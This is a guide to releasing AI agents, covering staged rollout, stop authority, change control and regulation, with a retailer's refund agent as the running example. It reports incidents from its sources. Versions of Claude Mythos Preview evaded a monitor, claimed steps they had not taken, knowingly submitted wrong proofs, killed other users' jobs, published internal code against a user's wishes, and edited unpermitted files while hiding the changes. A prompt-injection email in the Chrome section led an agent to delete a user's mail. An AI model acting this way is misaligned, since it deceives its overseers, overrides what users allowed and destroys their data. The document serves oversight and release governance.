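The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

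The accounts of Amazon's response conflict more sharply. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's foundations, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. He also acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. Other press reports said that for 90 days, two people would have to review changes to about 335 critical systems, and less senior engineers would need a senior colleague's sign-off for changes made with AI. Amazon denied to Fortune that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

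Part of this conflict may be about wording. A two-person review for every change to a critical system is not a rule about AI, so Amazon's denial could be accurate even if it introduced that review. But the denial directly contradicts the reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes. The internal documents make it likely that Amazon tightened its approval process in some way, but they don't establish whether that rule existed.

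Of the two reported measures, the rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers declaring that they used AI, which becomes less informative once nearly everyone does. It is unclear whether this rule would have applied to the incident Amazon described, in which an agent gave advice but wrote no code. The rule based on the system's importance would have applied if the system was on the list, whether a person or an AI had suggested the change. A second reviewer might still have missed the error, especially if they had read the same outdated wiki.

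The retailer should follow the second approach and decide who must approve a change by what it could affect. Raising the bulk-refund cap from 200 orders to 20,000 creates the same risk whether a colleague or a coding agent suggested it. A time limit like the reported 90 days is also worth copying. The retailer could try two-person review for a quarter, compare failures and delays with the previous quarter, and drop the rule if it added delays without reducing failures.

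## Staged rollout, rollback and re-approval

The chief operating officer's sign-off lets the refund agent pay out up to $10,000 a day without human approval, but the agent doesn't have to start at that limit. In a staged rollout, the retailer widens the agent's users, access and independence in steps, with the early steps small enough that a mistake does little harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend this for agents in general, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or narrow an agent's scope.

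### Four stages for the refund agent

At first, the agent reads live conversations and records which refunds it would pay, without paying them. Staff handle the same conversations as usual. They shouldn't see the agent's proposals, because they might copy them and spoil the comparison. This stage tests the agent on current customers and fraud, but it can't test payments because the agent doesn't make any.

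Support staff use the agent next. It issues real refunds, but only when a staff member asks, and they see the result at once. Staff are good at noticing odd behaviour, but they write clearer requests than customers do and have no reason to lie to get a refund. Success at this stage is therefore weak evidence that the agent will work well with the public.

The agent then serves 5% of customers, with lower limits than the sign-off allows. The retailer should choose these customers at random, since volunteers may be more patient or more honest than the rest. If this stage goes well, the agent serves all customers with the full limits.

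| Stage | Limits | Move up | Stay | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | No payments | At most 12 of 2,000 proposals are wrong | Staff and agent disagree, and nobody yet knows who was right | To testing, after a harmful proposal that the gate would have allowed |
| Support staff | $100 a refund, $2,000 a day | Two weeks with no harmful action, and a successful stop on the live system | Staff have issued fewer than 500 refunds with it | To proposals only, after any harmful action |
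| 5% of customers | $50 a refund, $500 a day | Four weeks with no harmful action and at most 3 wrong refunds, and the outside firm has reported on its attacks | Engineers are still fixing faults that the firm found | To staff only, after a harmful action or a fourth wrong refund |
| All customers | $100 a refund, $10,000 a day | No further stage without a new sign-off | Results stay within the sign-off | To 5% of customers, if a month brings more than five harmful actions or more than 1% of checked refunds are wrong |

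The daily limits matter because people take time to notice a fault. If the fraud team checks refunds once a week, a fault could run for seven days. That could cost $70,000 at the full limit but only $3,500 at the small group's limit.

The 5% of customers will ask for about 230 refunds in four weeks, few enough for the fraud team to check them all. Checking them is enough to expose a serious fault but not a slight one. An agent that got 5% of refunds wrong would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of passing, but one that got 2% wrong would pass about a third of the time.

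These stages take nearly eight weeks, so an agent signed off on 2 November would reach all customers in the last week of December, after most of the holiday rush. The retailer could save 12 days by collecting proposals while testers are still at work, if somebody approves the agent's access to live conversations. Shortening the later stages would save more time, but a fault would cost the most during the busiest weeks, when staff would also have the least time to look for one.

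A person should approve each move to a later stage, but a return to an earlier one can be automatic. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones by itself. Suppose refunds triple one morning, and nobody knows whether the cause is a fault or a late delivery van. At normal volume, sending every refund to a supervisor for the day would require about 167 approvals, which cost $333 at $2 each. A fault could cost $10,000, and supervisors who catch 60% of errors would save $6,000 of that. Returning to the earlier stage is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 6%, or about 17% if the number of approvals also triples.

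### Internal use as a release

Use by a company's own staff needs a sign-off, limits and monitoring like any other release, though companies can easily treat it as more testing. The retailer's support staff would be paying out real money, and an internal agent may have more access than a public one.

Anthropic tightened its rules on staff use of new models in February 2026. It had previously let staff use a new model, including in coding agents that can act without approval of each step, as soon as tests during training suggested the model was ready. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, this model's capabilities had grown so much that the company wanted some assurance the model would not damage internal systems.

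For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of internal agents such as Claude Code and gave it only to a small group of testers. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. These included:

- automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, with a variant in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
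- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
- a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. Internal use began on 24 February.

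The review found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. When testers gave it malicious standing instructions, it once revealed them to the user instead of following them. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not, and it knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard mathematical problems.

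The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model for ordinary work. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions earlier than the one it gave to outside partners. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. Another published internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept its changes out of the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

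It gives several reasons the review missed this. The incidents tended to arise in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in automated tests. Only a few testers had access to the model, so it wasn't tried on the variety of work that staff later gave it. A 24-hour deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Some incidents were simply too rare for the review to be likely to catch. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so a review of 10,000 sessions would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one.

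Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier version and more tests inside real agents. It is unclear whether Anthropic has done so. The Mythos Preview card described the review in the introduction to its alignment assessment. That introduction has no section on a review before internal use in two later cards, although one card lists automated monitoring of internal use and the other lists "internal deployment monitoring". Anthropic may have continued the reviews without giving them a section.

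*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that tests before deployment are necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The Mythos incidents only partly support this approach, because monitoring detected some of the harm after it had happened, and nobody can be sure of recalling code from a public web page. Staged deployment also needs tight permissions, so that the company can tolerate the failures it uncovers.

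Later evidence can also change a company's earlier judgement. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A sign-off based on the earlier estimate would be worth reviewing.

### How Anthropic released its browser agent

Anthropic's browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome, is a rare case of a staged release with published figures. It reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms using the accounts its user is logged in to. An attacker can therefore try to hijack it by putting instructions in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection.

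| Step | Who could use it | What Anthropic tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 attack cases, without and with the new safeguards | 23.6% without, 11.2% with |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker that adapts and gets 100 tries in each setting | 1.4% |
| General availability, 2026 | All paid plans | Newer models with all safeguards, against stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

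Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an attack that succeeded before the pilot, in which an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. At first, Anthropic blocked financial sites and some other risky categories, and the agent asked before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data. Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to study more kinds of attack and get their success rates "much closer to zero".

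Willison (2025), a software developer, still criticized the pilot, calling 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubting that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. At that rate, a user who faced ten independent attacks would have about a 70% chance of falling victim to at least one. But the figure applied to an experimental mode that Anthropic did not recommend, in which the agent could act without most confirmations. The default settings were presumably safer, though people who confirm many actions stop reading the requests carefully.

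By November, most of the improvement had come from better safeguards. The new adaptive attacker succeeded against the older Sonnet 4 model 10.7% of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 but keeping the old safeguards would have cut the rate only to 7.6%. Anthropic said that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk. It later reported that a version running Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate below 0.08% on an internal test that combined known techniques.

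The last step shows how much a result depends on the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its older evaluation succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired that evaluation and used stronger attacks. Against these, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had released much the same combination to all Max subscribers based on a 1.4% failure rate. The rate was higher because the attacks had improved, as real attackers' methods also do, and not because the agent had got worse. The figures in the table come from different tests and settings, so they do not form a single trend.

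The retailer should state a number in advance, because "much closer to zero" lets the company decide afterwards what counts as close enough. It should also make major changes separately. Anthropic announced wider access and automatic approval of actions at the same time, which would have made it harder to tell which change had caused any problems that followed. The announcements report how often test attacks succeeded, but not how often real ones did. For the refund agent, the fraud team's checks on live refunds would provide that missing information.

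### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staged installation and rollback can both fail badly, as they did in 2012 at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker. Knight had no AI agent, but its order router sent trades to the market faster than anyone could check them. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

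In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. Engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg without it. In 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused an order setting, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg.

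Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check.

The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

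Knight installed the code in stages, but the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the earlier stages had no orders from it to process and could not reveal the fault. A staged rollout gives warning only if the software does real work at each stage while somebody watches the results.

Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits.

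Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so it kept trading while staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which restored the old software. Orders carrying the flag were still arriving, and they now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server, and that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident, in which test data left in a live system had cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that system without checking whether others could send wrong orders. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

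### Who may stop the agent

At the retailer, any supervisor, fraud investigator or engineer on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. Restarting it should require approval from the chief operating officer or a named deputy, after someone has explained the fault. A needless stop delays some refunds, but the retailer may lose thousands of dollars while a supervisor looks for an executive. Managers should not blame anyone for a false alarm, or staff will hesitate to stop the agent.

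Staff need both a pause and a full stop. The pause blocks refunds at the policy gate while the agent continues to answer questions about orders. The full stop also revokes the agent's credentials, ends its sessions and cancels queued payments. The payment system must also reject keys issued before the stop. Otherwise, the agent could still use a five-minute key issued at 2:59 to pay a refund after a stop at 3:00.

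Some stops should be automatic. Unlike Knight's $2 million limit, the retailer's daily total is part of the gate, which checks it before each payment. The retailer could also pause the agent after 30 refunds in an hour. The agent averages about seven, so this limit would rarely interrupt ordinary business, and it would hold the loss from a sudden fault to $3,000. The limits should be lower at night if nobody is on duty.

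Whoever stops the agent also needs to know what to restore. The agencies recommend returning to a version with known good behaviour. Given what happened at Knight, it seems wise to pause the agent first, then restore everything in the release manifest together, including the gate's rules and the format of the data it receives. Staff should then run a few test refunds before the agent resumes work.

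### Undoing what an agent has done

Rollback does not reverse an agent's past actions, so staff have to repair those separately.

Records are the easiest to repair if the retailer has prepared. Staff should reverse the agent's wrong entries one by one, because restoring last night's copy of the order database would also erase every genuine order since then. Reversing them requires a log of each entry's old and new values. To recover deleted records, staff need a backup that the agent's credentials cannot access, unlike the backups PocketOS lost.

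Refunds are harder to reverse once the payment has left the queue, because recovering $40 from a customer may cost more than that in staff time and goodwill. If an email has disclosed another customer's address, staff can only warn that customer and ask the recipient to delete the email.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and, if it ever allows bulk refunds, hold each batch for two hours after finance approves it. Railway's 48-hour wait before it deletes a volume works the same way. Delays are a poor fit for small refunds, where speed is much of the agent's value, but refunds for a product recall don't need to go out within minutes. A delay helps only if someone checks the queue before it ends.

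### Which changes need a new sign-off

The refund agent's sign-off expires if anyone changes a part listed in the release manifest. Under a strict reading, even correcting a spelling mistake in the greeting would end the sign-off. The retailer needs a more workable rule, based on whether the existing evidence still applies to the changed agent.

| What changes | Example | Why the old evidence may not apply | Who approves |
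|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's next version | It may make different mistakes and ask for approval more or less often | Chief operating officer |
| Instructions | A new greeting | Probably little effect, but small edits can surprise | A second engineer, if the tests pass |
| Instructions | A more generous returns policy | The agent will pay claims that it used to refuse | Chief operating officer |
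| Tools | A tool that issues store credit | New actions, and new combinations with old ones | Chief operating officer, after a design review |
| Data sources | Recall notices emailed by suppliers | A new route for planted instructions | Chief operating officer, after security's advice |
| Permissions | A $500 limit instead of $100 | Each mistake can cost five times as much | Chief operating officer |
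| Users | Business customers with $2,000 orders | Testers never tried their kind of complaint | Chief operating officer |

Staff can lower a limit or remove a tool without prior approval, because waiting could do harm in an emergency. They should still record the change and watch the results. For instance, cutting the refund limit from $100 to $20 would send many more refunds to supervisors, who might then approve them with less care.

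Some changes happen without the retailer choosing them. A supplier may alter a model but keep its name, or thieves may find a new trick. The retailer should ask the supplier for a version of the model that won't change. It can also run the same 50 test conversations every night, which would reveal a large change in behaviour by morning.

### Approving changes in advance

Sending every change in the table to an executive would be slow. An alternative is to approve a type of change in advance, along with the tests it must pass.

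The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed scheme for authorising changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and wants to retrain it every year on new images, each retraining might require another submission. Under a law passed in December 2022, the company can instead include a predetermined change control plan in a submission. If the FDA authorises the device with that plan, the company can make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024.

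A plan has three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and how the device should perform after it.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and explains how the tests reduce those risks.

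The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, goes through the decision for each change. The company checks whether the plan describes the change, then whether it made the change by the planned methods and met the planned standards. If so, it records its analysis and goes ahead. Otherwise, it has to work out whether the change needs a new submission, as most such changes do.

According to the December 2024 text, if a company releases a retrained version that misses a pass mark in its plan, the device would generally become illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission, so a company cannot simply lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. The FDA also recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs.

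When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its device with an earlier one that has a plan, it must use the earlier device as it stood before any changes under that plan. This rule protects against slow decline. The retailer should likewise compare every version of the refund agent with the one that the chief operating officer signed. If each new version could be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five upgrades could raise the error rate from 0.5% to 1.5% without any single upgrade looking bad.

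### A model upgrade for the refund agent

The retailer knows that its supplier will retire the agent's model in the spring. When the sign-off comes up for renewal in January, the chief operating officer could approve this plan along with it:

| Part of the plan | Model upgrade |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Replace the model with the supplier's next version in the same family, and adjust the wording of the prompt to suit it. Tools, credentials, limits, gate rules, data sources and users stay the same. |
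| Modification protocol | Repeat the release tests on new conversations, with the same thresholds. Compare the results with those of the signed version. Then repeat the rollout from proposals only to 5% of customers. |
| Impact assessment | The agent stays in service and may make fewer mistakes. It may also make new ones, pay doubtful claims more readily or look harder for a way around a refusal. The gate, the daily total and the rule that refunds go only to the original card limit the damage. |

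Suppose the new model makes seven errors in 2,000 ordinary conversations, within the threshold of 12. But in 300 attacks, it makes nine harmful proposals after planted instructions, exceeding the threshold of six. The gate blocks all nine, but under the plan the product team can't excuse them on the grounds that no harm resulted. The upgrade needs either a fix and a retest or a new decision by the chief operating officer, who could accept it with a lower refund limit.

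The new model may also be able to read photographs of damaged goods. That ability needs its own tests and sign-off before the team switches it on, even if the model passes every other test, because the plan doesn't describe it and the current sign-off excludes it.

One reason to trust such a plan less than a medical one is that a manufacturer that retrains its own device knows what data it added, while the retailer receives a replacement built by another company and may learn little about what changed. A better score also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model on nearly every measure and also its riskiest, partly because staff gave it harder work and watched it less. The plan should therefore approve the upgrade for no more than 5% of customers. The chief operating officer can then sign off on the wider release after seeing the live results.

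The team also has to start early. The stages up to 5% of customers take 54 days, so if the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the team has only six days for the tests. The retailer can't return to the old model once the supplier switches it off, so if the new model fails after that, the agent will have to go back to proposing refunds for staff to pay, or stop.

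## What laws and standards require

The retailer designed its release process to protect its own money and its customers, but outside rules may add steps, records and checks. A law binds everyone it covers and an authority can penalise those who break it. A voluntary commitment depends mostly on the company keeping its word. A technical standard describes a method and usually becomes compulsory only when a law or contract refers to it. Official guidance is also voluntary, but some regulators check whether companies follow it.

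| Rule | Force | Whom it covers | Step it affects | Record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Design, testing, oversight and live use | Risk file, technical documents, signed declaration, logs | Usually the provider first, then national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Law, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Internal use and release | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | State attorney general and emergency office |
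| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Law, since 2011 | Brokers with access to markets | Limits on each order | Written controls, yearly review and certificate | The SEC and the brokers' own regulator |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Guidance | Banks | Testing and approval of models | List of models, validation reports | Bank examiners |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to a law | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Release decision | Safety framework, model report | The EU's AI Office |
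| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Training, release and live use | Reports to a board committee | Auditors the companies hire |
| Singapore's agent framework | Guidance | Any organisation using agents | Every step | None compulsory | Nobody |
| NIST's agent work | Voluntary standards, in progress | Any organisation using agents | Permissions and security | Depends on the control | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

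### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices safe. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use is both. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers providers selling into the EU wherever they are based.

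Refunds are not on the list. But if the retailer gave the agent a tool for deciding which customers may pay for a new kitchen in instalments, the agent would probably become a high-risk system, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list.

Under Article 9, the provider would then have to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep reviewing them while the agent is in service. It would have to remove risks by design where it can, judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall, and test the agent before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. The retailer already does most of this, but for a different purpose. Article 9 covers risks to people, such as wrongly refusing credit to older customers, and generally not the retailer's own losses, such as losing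 a month of sales through a mistaken bulk refund.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the agent be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. It does not require a person to approve every action, though it does require two people to confirm a match by certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A supervisor with the right screen, training and stop button might satisfy the article and still miss most bad decisions, so the retailer would need to keep planting errors in the approval queue.

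Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and report the problem if it becomes dangerous. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

For most systems on the Annex III list, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. It then signs a declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and job, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the retailer's sign-off record. National authorities can demand the documents, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

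### The new EU dates

Most high-risk duties under the EU AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's note *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in both the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance.

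Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which a high-risk system already in service on the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An instalment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a competitor's agent launched a month later.

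The exemption also gives the retailer a reason to put off improvements, since a significant change in design would end it. Whether a new model from the supplier counts as such a change is debatable. If it does, few agents will stay exempt for long, because suppliers keep retiring old models.

Once the duties apply, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start generally do not count as substantial, so the Act allows something like the FDA's change control plans.

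### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Under the act, a catastrophe is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is more than twice Knight Capital's loss.

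SB 53 is unusual in covering a company's internal use of its own models. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. Anthropic's incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview show why requirements for internal use are worthwhile.

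The developer must also describe its internal governance and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who assess or manage these risks are protected if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them a way to do so anonymously.

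The state does not approve releases. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The bigger weakness is that the developer writes the framework it has to follow, and a vague framework is easier to obey. Publication helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare frameworks and notice when a company weakens its own. A company that makes a material change must publish it, with its reasons, within 30 days.

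### Rule 15c3-5 and automated trading

Financial regulators dealt with software that acts faster than people can check it long before AI agents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. The rule has three parts that are relevant here:

- **Limits before each order.** The broker's system must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that has an implausible price or size, or that looks like a duplicate.
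- **Control by the broker.** The limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some checks that another broker can do better. A broker can buy the software from a vendor, but it can't let the customer whose orders are being checked adjust the limits.
- **Yearly certification.** The broker reviews its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive then certifies that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

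Much of this also applies to agents. The retailer's policy gate already applies similar limits before each refund. The retailer should control those limits itself, so that neither the agent nor the model's supplier can raise them. A certificate from the chief executive would also make it harder for senior managers to say later that nobody told them how the limits worked.

The rule works less well for actions that have no natural size. A trading system can compare an order with the market price, but no number shows that an email contains the wrong customer's address. Even for payments, the limits catch refunds that are too large or repeated, but not those that are wrong for other reasons, such as the refund for the unreturned kettle.

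The retailer can't fully match the broker's exclusive control either, because although it controls its gate, an outside provider supplies its model. A yearly review is also too slow for an agent whose prompt changes every week, since about 50 versions could go live between one certificate and the next. The retailer would need to test each change and use the yearly review to check the controls as a whole.

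The value of certification also depends on the quality of the review behind it. Knight was already subject to this rule when its router malfunctioned.

### US bank guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which US banks followed for 15 years. The agencies asked banks to keep a list of their models, have people other than the developers validate them, and document their limitations. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge, incentives and influence to get a model changed. The same test is useful for the retailer's head of security, who may have the knowledge but lack the influence.

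In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. The new version keeps the main ideas and puts more weight on fitting the effort to the risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores a card payment for fraud, but not an agent that reads the score and refunds the payment.

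Despite this gap, examiners can object to any unsafe practice. Banks can also voluntarily apply the old principles to agents. Independent validation seems at least as useful for an agent as for a fraud score, although a validator would have to test the agent's tools and permissions as well as its model.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and show how it does so. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

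That chapter is the most specific of these documents about who should be responsible for risk. It divides the work into four parts:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Closest role at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | The board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | The chief operating officer and the risk owners |
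| Support and monitoring | Helping with the assessments and checking on them | The head of security |
| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body evidence that the process works | The internal auditor |

Under the code, the company must assign these responsibilities clearly across its board, executives and operational teams, and provide enough staff, money and computing power to carry them out. It must also decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable before going ahead, and send the AI Office a report on the model. The code does not give anyone a veto. The assurance role is very important because the executive responsible for a risk could still be the person who most wants the launch.

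The AI Office supervises these developers. Fines for breaking the general-purpose duties became possible on 2 August 2026, when the last of the relevant articles took effect.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

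Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
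3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord's wording about technical systems is a response to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. The controls apply during training, so the accord also covers models before any customer uses them.

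The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

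A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but there is no deadline for completing the audit. The January deadline is for standards, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no deadline for having the safeguards fully working and no clear penalties. The published commitments do not specify whether the public will see the auditors' findings or whether a bad finding should delay a release.

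Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them. Letting the refund agent's product team choose which tests to report creates the same problem.

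The accord still has some value because it attaches senior executives' names to specific commitments and gives journalists and investors dates to ask about. But until the companies publish their standards, outsiders can't tell whether the accord has changed how the companies decide on releases.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards

IMDA launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Like the six agencies' guidance, it is advice. It has four parts:

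- Assess and limit the risks in advance, for example by restricting an agent's tools and access.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibility among managers, developers, security staff, users and outside suppliers, and by setting points at which a person must approve.
- Use technical controls throughout, including tests before release, a gradual rollout and live monitoring.
- Help users act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact when it goes wrong.

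The framework covers more of the release process than any of the laws above, and it deals with agents of ordinary size. The retailer could use it as a checklist. However, nobody checks whether an organisation has followed it, and each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, though IMDA says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

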